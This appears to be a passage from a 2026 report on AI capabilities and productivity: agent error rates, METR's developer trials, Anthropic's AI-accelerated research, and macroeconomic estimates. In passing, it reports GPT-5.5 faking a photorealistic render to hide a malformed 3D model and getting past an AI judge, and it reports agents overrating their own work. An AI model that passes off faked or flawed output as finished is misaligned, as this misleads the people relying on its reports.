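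Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the test, but the sample was small, at 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues also dropped the basic chart from the test because a model could already do it. That is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but if they remove every task that models master, the test will always show that models can't do Epoch's work. The same caution applies to a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), in which none of six models met the standard for employees.

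The kinds of errors AI makes have also changed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer mainly simple mistakes or invented facts. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. It did research and web design that Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and a check found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but caught none of them itself. These are one person's impressions, and Mollick admits it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model lacked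 taste or the instructions were too vague.

Progress looks more even on ordinary text tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 such tasks. They found that models were mostly improving steadily across tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This is consistent with the examples from Epoch and Mollick, because a system can get better at everything and still be much better at some things than at others. But it suggests that people who follow AI through its most spectacular successes and failures overestimate how uneven its abilities are.

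### How errors add up over many steps

An agent has many chances to make an error in a job with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right would therefore complete a 20-step job without an error about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, it would do so about 82 percent of the time. To complete 95 percent of 20-step jobs without an error, it would have to get about 99.7 percent of its steps right.

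The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that any error makes the job fail and that errors are independent. If the errors cluster in a few difficult jobs, the agent completes more than 36 percent of all jobs. In the extreme case, where 5 percent of the jobs go wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly, it completes 95 percent. METR found that an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, which suggests that errors do cluster.

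Many errors also do little harm. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi-k2.5 on almost 5,000 simulated office jobs. The model had to issue commands to other programs and got only about 60 percent of the required commands right. If every wrong command ruined the job, the model would complete a job with five commands only 8 percent of the time. Yet its average score for carrying out the overall workflow was 4.08 out of 5, because it typically had the right plan and got details wrong. The score may be too high, since the model wrote the scenarios and AI did the grading, and few jobs went well on every measure.

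An agent can complete long tasks more reliably if it finds and corrects its own errors. Suppose it makes an error in 5 percent of its steps but catches and repairs four out of five. Only 1 percent of the steps then end in an error, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 percent. Making only a fifth as many errors in the first place would raise it by the same amount.

This works only if the error is visible to the agent and the agent looks. GPT-5 used to leave black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues then told it to turn its finished pages into images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it looked at its work rose from 15 to 97 percent, and the squares disappeared. The share of its slide files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Agents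 in the Remote Labor Index also did better when a separate critic opened their files and sent back faulty work, because the agents tended to overrate their own output.

An AI judge with the same weaknesses as the AI it evaluates misses the same errors. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it from several sides, and operating such software is among the things agents do worst. Astra's mistake at Epoch was hard to catch because the experiment ran to the end and produced numbers, with no sign of a failure.

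If neither the agent nor its user catches an error, somebody else has to deal with it. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes a survey in which 40 percent of workers had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked plausible but had little substance. They spent almost two hours on each case.

### Agents in actual use

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check their work in a way that office workers cannot. Source code is the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler turns it into machine code, which is all that buyers of a game get. To recover the source, a hobbyist writes a candidate for one small part of the game, compiles it and compares the result with the original. If the two match exactly, that part is finished. An AI agent can run this comparison itself as often as needed. Even with only a 30 percent chance of success per attempt,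 it would need just over three attempts per part on average, and no error would carry over into the next part.

Volunteer teams used to spend years decompiling a single game. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), hobbyists were doing this work with AI by October 2026, and the site decomp.dev announced its closure because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the AI agents' success to the automatic check of their output against the original.

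This is strong evidence that agents can do long and valuable work outside a laboratory's tests. How far it extends depends on how much other work comes with a finished original to compare against. A bank moving an old payroll program into a modern programming language can run both versions on the same data and look for differences, but someone who needs a new payroll program has nothing to compare it with. Since the hobbyists work for free, even a hundredfold speedup would hardly show up in GDP.

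Consumer agents work under nearly the opposite conditions. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on December 2 opened them to people who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

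Like OpenAI's count of weekly users, that figure measures adoption, not how often the agent gets errands right or whether it saves people time. No program can check whether the agent bought the shoes the user would have chosen, and the agent can't take back an email it has sent. If an errand takes ten minutes by hand and two minutes to delegate, the agent saves eight minutes when it gets the errand right. If each mistake takes the user an hour of returns and apologies to fix, delegating saves time on average only if the agent makes mistakes in fewer than about 13 percent of errands. Mistakes become rarer if the user approves every purchase beforehand, but delegating then takes longer.

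Mollick tried something more ambitious and told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of business students, but stopped the experiment before the business opened, fearing it would take customers' money and serve them poorly. So nobody knows whether the agent could have run the business alone. Mollick suspects that with a few hours of human work a week, it would be worth trying for real.

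## Measured and felt speedup among programmers and AI researchers

Most people who use AI at work use it for parts of their job, so its economic effect depends largely on their speedup, which is how much faster they do the same work with AI than without it. Their own estimates of this speedup are unreliable. Hardly anyone does the same task both with and without AI, so people have to guess how long the other way would have taken.

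Programmers offer the best check on such guesses. Many of them adopted AI early, and METR has run two trials in which it randomly chose the tasks they could use AI for.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's original trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants, whom METR paid $150 an hour, were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone may read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes to them. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

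Each developer listed real tasks, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task or had to do without generative AI. When they could use AI, developers could pick any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Either way, they worked until they were satisfied with the code, made any changes a reviewer asked for, and noted how long it all took. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

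METR measured the change in time:

time change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −50 percent would mean that AI halves the time a task takes. Becker and colleagues also adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, in case one side of the comparison had more easy tasks by chance.

AI increased the time the developers took by 19 percent. Before the trial, they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24 percent. Outside experts had expected an even larger reduction, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

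A task that took 100 minutes by hand therefore took about 119 minutes with AI, but would have taken 80 if the developers' belief had been right. They overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. They knew how long their tasks had taken because they had recorded the times themselves, but they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe for a single task.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among people who had little to gain from them. The longest time horizon METR had measured for an AI model was then about an hour, compared with 27 hours now. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. METR had also asked them to split up tasks that would take more than two hours, which left little room for the long, self-contained jobs that agents have since learned to do. People who have spent years on a project are also hard to outperform on it. METR found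 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible influences on the result and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, evidence that six did not, and no clear answer for the other nine. Many of the contributing influences are specific to this setting, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI is useless in others.

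Developers may keep misjudging their speedup even as the tools improve, because a better model doesn't help a person guess how long a task would have taken by hand. Guessing probably gets harder once people stop working by hand. The factor of 1.5 comes from only 16 people in one trade, so it can't be used to correct other people's estimates. But an error that large would mean that someone who reports saving 20 percent of their time may have saved none. It would take a much larger error to explain away a reported tenfold speedup. The same caution applies to executives who estimate what AI has done for their firms.

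### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they considered the data an unreliable measure of AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

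METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time the returning developers took by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. These estimates imply that the returning developers were about 1.22 times as fast with AI and the new ones about 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

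The returning developers' shift from a slowdown to a speedup suggests that newer tools helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because only ten of the original 16 came back, and the interval for the original result, +2 to +39 percent, overlaps slightly with the new one. METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now than they did in early 2025, but bases this partly on conversations with them. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

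The first problem with the trial is who took part. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers no longer wanted to. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to stay away, so the trial mostly measured developers who expect less from it.

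The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent of them told METR that they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submitted.

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI. The other two are of the kind that participant described, and each takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten tasks take 80 hours by hand and 42.4 hours with AI, a time change of −47 percent, so the developer works almost twice as fast with AI. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial compares 40 hours with 38.4 and finds a time change of −4 percent, even if it measures every task accurately.

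METR believes the distortion is limited because refusals and withheld tasks involved only a minority of developers and tasks. But as the example shows, a minority of tasks can account for nearly all of the time saved.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mainly abandon the long tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

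METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and a developer who would have accepted a tedious week at the old rate might refuse at the new one. The refusals are therefore not clear evidence that AI had become more useful. They also reflect what developers expect or enjoy, and in the original trial their expectations were wrong.

Timing tasks also became harder because some developers now ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand. An agent also needs an hour, but its user spends only ten minutes instructing it and checking the result, and works on an unrelated task for the other fifty. Logging the full hour shows no speedup, while logging only the ten minutes shows a sixfold speedup. The second figure is closer to the truth, but it leaves out the time lost switching between tasks.

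Some participants said their work differed between conditions, for instance because they wrote more tests or documentation in one of them. Others said they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had agents. Comparing hours does not capture either change.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. As the tools improve, a trial of this design will lose more of their keenest users, whose speedup matters most for judging what AI can do. METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same task, which was to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight,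 a speedup of 1.8. This is a large gain between two models of the same year, but it comes from a single task with a checkable result, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

### From faster coding to faster work

Even a perfect trial of this kind would only time individual tasks. A programmer's week also includes meetings, planning, and reading other people's code. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole process when only one part of it gets faster:

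total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding is 30 percent of the work and becomes three times as fast, the total speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25. In a 40-hour week, the 12 hours of coding shrink to 4, and the same work takes 32 hours. If AI did the coding instantly, the work would still take 28 hours, for a speedup of 1.43. The Gradient's economy of think-pieces and buildings follows the same formula, with p = 0.5 and s = 100.

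The speedup shrinks if faster coding creates other work. If the programmer in this example needs three extra hours a week to review what the AI wrote, the total rises from 32 hours to 35, and the speedup falls from 1.25 to 1.14.

Something like this happens at companies that use AI heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law and reports that human code review became a bottleneck once the company produced more code. Its employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than those without, but did not release correspondingly more software.

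Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, so it sometimes underestimates the speedup. When coding takes much less time, a team that used to spend a week arguing over which of two designs to build can build both and compare them, replacing some of the arguing with coding. How much work can shift in this way is central to the dispute over what AI has done for researchers at AI companies.

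### Eight times as much code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day, on average, as they had before AI agents came into use. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

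In METR's 2025 trial, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but a count of lines of code would have suggested that developers had become more productive. Among ten developers who had completed tasks under both conditions, the finished code was about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, with a wide interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Combined with the increase in time, that implies lines of code per hour rose by roughly half.

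Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had not planned to pay someone to spend four years on them. They were therefore probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's salary, and it would be wrong to count them as four years saved.

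Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026, and the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about developers' self-estimates, but considers the overall claim plausible.

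*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains what the claim would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers such a large effect very unlikely. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report, provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

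Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to get from the line count to a researcher's total output without relying on anyone's impressions. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and that AI helps them with nothing else. Under Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast coding could only double their output. Kwa starts instead from a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

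Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and code output grows eightfold while other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The formulas differ because under Amdahl's law, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, more code can partly make up for less of everything else. For example, a researcher who can test ten ideas in an afternoon doesn't need to think as hard about which one to test.

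Kwa argues that the eightfold growth in code is evidence that researchers don't need code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, researchers who had spent half their time on it could do twice as much other work. With fixed proportions, they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work. If code is a fairly poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time out of coding, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast for code to have grown eightfold, and total output has risen by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers now spend nearly all their time on it, coding needs to be only 4.2 times as fast, and total output has risen by a factor of 3.07. The output estimate changes little because the assumptions that imply much faster coding also imply that the additional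 code is less useful.

The argument depends on researchers writing code only when it is the best use of their time. Kwa doubts this is always true. Writing code with AI can be fun, and people at METR now produce programs they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. A reader who finds fixed proportions plausible could instead conclude that much of Anthropic's new code isn't worth writing.

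If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also as long-winded as it was in METR's 2025 trial, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate but notes that others at METR disagree. It is not hard to get a lower figure. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, useful code has grown by a factor of 2.7 and research output by a factor of only 1.6. But all of these figures leave out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

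An eightfold rise in code therefore probably reflects a real and substantial speedup among Anthropic's researchers, but one closer to twofold than to eightfold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company could also look at what its researchers are meant to produce, which at Anthropic is better AI models. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tries to measure whether the models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI.

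According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to the work from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff members and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

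The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that the arrival of Mythos Preview was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

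The confidence interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and under other assumptions the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these other assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is Lewis's problem of a scale without a unit, since we can't tell from the scores alone whether ten points near the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points further down.

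The acceleration also depends on which companies are counted, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison.

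Most of the METR team nonetheless judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, partly because of evidence they could not publish. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the finding concerns only well-specified tasks, on which benchmarks are most reliable.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

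Faster progress could have other causes, such as more staff or more computing power. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, 80 percent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, and the other causes alone to about 1.2 times.

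The 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate, and METR attaches substantial uncertainty to it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. There was also no control group, such as a comparable company that went without AI over the same months.

The evidence Anthropic redacted includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly its training methods are improving, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic's reason is plausible, since knowing how to make faster progress would be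 valuable to competitors. METR is a careful evaluator, but the public can see only part of the evidence for its conclusion.

Anthropic had given the public a slightly different impression in August, when it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. By Brinsa's account, a private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With a range from 1.1 to 2.9, it is impossible to tell from the public evidence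 alone whether the pace has doubled.

### Felt speedup and the pace of progress

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff took part in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which they voted with emoji. On average they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR regards this as very loose evidence. The various figures from Anthropic are easier to compare side by side:

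| What changed | Multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per person per day, spring 2026 | 8 | Anthropic's count of lines |
| Own output, March 2026 | 4 | Median estimate of 130 employees |
| Speed at own work, October 2026 | 12 | Informal staff polls |
| Research output due to coding agents, spring 2026 | About 2.5 | Kwa's model |
| Pace at which models improve, since October 2025 | 1.9 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |

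These numbers need not contradict one another, because they refer to different things. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days and then wait just as long as before for the training run to finish. By Amdahl's law, people working 12 times as fast would double the pace of progress if their work used to take about 55 percent of the total time and the other 45 percent had not changed. But the figures could also differ because the staff are mistaken, as METR's developers were. If they overestimated AI's effect by the same factor of 1.5, they would be working 8 times as fast, not 12. Nobody has tested this at Anthropic, so the true error could be much larger or smaller.

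Kwa's estimate fits METR's result quite well. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with the researchers' speedup raised to the power of 0.55, because research also depends on computing power. Researchers who are 2.5 times as fast would then raise the pace by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. That matches the part of the 1.9 that METR tentatively credits to AI. However, both estimates are too rough to expect such a close match, and the two comparisons use different baseline periods.

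Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much larger speedup from the same METR assessment. Cotra did not work on it. The argument runs in three steps:

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Growth in computing power has not accelerated, so better methods have to account for all of the additional progress. If each source used to supply half of it, methods must now advance three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
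2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important, a given speedup of the researchers raises the pace only by its square root. To make methods advance two to three times as fast, researchers have to be four to nine times as fast.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress they need a still larger speedup to keep up the pace, perhaps around tenfold.

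Cotra points out that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speedup that the staff report. But the calculation leaves room for choice, which weakens its support for their estimate. In Kwa's version, researchers need to be only 3.5 times as fast for the pace to double. Both versions depend on how much computing power matters relative to people, which nobody outside the companies can measure well, so a doubling of the pace is compatible with either figure. This doesn't change METR's interpretation of the polls, and the best-supported conclusion is that AI has probably made Anthropic's researchers at least about twice as fast.

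Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

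## How savings on single tasks add up to national output

If AI lets an accounts clerk process invoices in half the time, the benefit to the country depends on how much of its work is invoice processing. Economists convert savings on single tasks into a national figure with a version of Hulten's theorem. Two well-known forecasts from 2024 apply this rule but differ almost tenfold because they use different inputs.

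### Hulten's theorem

Imagine an economy that spends $100 on all its work, including $5 on invoices. AI cuts the cost of the invoices by 15 percent, or 75 cents, so the economy can produce everything it did before for $99.25. If it spends the spare 75 cents on more of everything, output rises by a factor of 100/99.25, or about 0.76 percent, with no more labor or capital than before. That is a gain in total factor productivity, and a simple product comes very close to it:

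gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of all costs × average cost saving on them

Here the product is 5 percent times 15 percent, or 0.75 percent.

The approximation holds only if prices reflect what things cost to produce, because otherwise a task's share of costs is a poor guide to its value. The people and machines that AI frees must also move to other work that is about as productive, since the time the clerk saves adds nothing to output if the clerk spends the afternoon idle.

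The rule is also reliable only when the saving is small relative to the whole economy, so it can't be trusted to estimate the effect of an economic transformation. Suppose AI cut costs by 90 percent in tasks that make up half of the economy. The rule gives a gain of 45 percent. If people want the cheaper products and everything else in fixed proportions, the true gain is 82 percent, as under Amdahl's law. If they keep spending half their money on the cheaper products, and so buy ten times as many, output more than triples. In the invoice example, where the saving is small, the three calculations all give between 0.75 and 0.82 percent.

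### Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the rule to estimate what AI will add to US productivity over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, had circulated a draft in April 2024, which put the gain at no more than 0.71 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four factors:

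0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

The 19.9 percent is the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI. It comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity on each task.

Only some exposed tasks are worth automating, and Acemoglu put that share at 23 percent. He took the number from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that US firms could profitably use AI for 23 percent of their vision tasks at current costs. Multiplying this by the exposed share gives about 4.6 percent of the economy.

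The 27 percent saving in labor is the average of two trials. In one, customer service agents became 14 percent more productive in their first month with an AI assistant. In the other, professionals who wrote with ChatGPT gained 40 percent. Because tasks also use offices, computers and other capital, on which AI saves nothing, Acemoglu multiplied this saving by labor's share of the costs, 57 percent, to get a saving of about 15 percent of an affected task's total cost.

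The two trials measure slightly different things. The writers took 40 percent less time, while the agents handled 14 percent more work per hour, which saves only 12 percent of the labor. Correcting this would lower the average only from 27 to 26 percent, but the difference matters much more for large gains. A worker whose output per hour triples, a gain of 200 percent, saves two thirds of the labor.

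A gain of 0.7 percent over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year, far too little to notice in national statistics. Acemoglu suspected that even this estimate was too high because the trials involved tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), allowing for harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to about 0.55 percent.

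### Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and labor's share but replaced the other three numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percent

That is 0.68 percentage points a year. The rule itself still works fairly well at this size. The gain would be 7.3 percent with fixed proportions and about 8.1 percent with constant spending shares.

Raising exposure from 19.9 to 60 percent triples the result, but it is the least secure of the changes. Two of the three studies that Aghion and Bunel consulted looked at tasks and found that just under a fifth were exposed. Aghion and Bunel chose the third, by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looked at the abilities that work requires. A job can require reading and reasoning, at which AI is strong, and still consist largely of tasks at a patient's bedside. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that exposed tasks account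 for about the same share of GDP as of all tasks. With exposure at 19.9 percent, their calculation gives only 2.3 percent.

They have a better case for raising the profitable share from 23 to 50 percent, which slightly more than doubles the result. The 23 percent is based on computing costs at the time of the study, so keeping it fixed in a ten-year forecast implies that AI won't get cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year. The vision study projects that at that rate, AI would pay off in about half of the tasks within a decade. If costs halved every year, it would pay off in about 80 percent.

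The increase in the labor saving, from 27 to 40 percent, contributes a factor of only 1.5. Aghion and Bunel used the customer service agents' later gain of about 25 percent instead of the first month's 14, which is reasonable for a ten-year forecast. They also included a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was narrowly defined. METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, suggests he was right to be cautious.

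Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points their median estimate and give a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The top of the range combines the highest value they found for each factor, and the bottom combines the lowest. They also compared AI with earlier technologies. If it matches the computer boom in the United States around the year 2000, it will add about 0.8 points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, about 1.3. These historical figures show how much large technological waves have raised productivity growth, but they assume that AI will have a similar effect.

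Other economists' estimates fall between those of the two papers or near the higher one. Three OECD economists, building on Acemoglu's method, estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to a summary of their paper by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

### Inputs for late 2026

Both 2024 papers relied on trials with models that are now several generations old, so the inputs need another look.

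Exposure is hard to update because re-rating tasks for better models can take tasks off the exposed list as well as add them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) re-rated tasks for current systems. Some tasks that used to require special software around the model are now directly exposed, because agents can use a browser and other digital tools. But the new ratings also class many more tasks as not exposed. Raters had to consider retrieved evidence and the conditions of the work, such as whether it has to happen in person, and they judged fewer borderline tasks to be exposed.

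Exposure also predicts actual use rather poorly. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they regularly use generative AI for. Even the best exposure scores explained only about half of the differences in use between occupations. One such score predicts that 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks use AI at work, but only 8 percent do. For construction equipment operators, it predicts 20 percent, but the actual share is 61 percent. The researchers suspect that privacy rules and rigid procedures hold back clerical workers, while people with more autonomy can use AI as they like.

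The profitable share has probably risen. A vision system for inspecting factory parts usually has to be custom-built, but an office worker can try a general-purpose model for $20 a month. Cost still matters for long agent runs, as the Remote Labor Index showed. Low cost doesn't guarantee use, either. In the four surveys that Bick and colleagues combined, from August 2025 to May 2026, the highest adoption rate for any task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

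The labor saving per task has risen too, at least for some kinds of work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Participants earned a fixed fee per task plus a bonus for good work. Excluding the bonus, those with AI earned 81 percent more per minute, which corresponds to roughly 45 percent less time per task. Expert graders also gave their work higher marks. Each additional year of model progress cut the time by another 8 percent.

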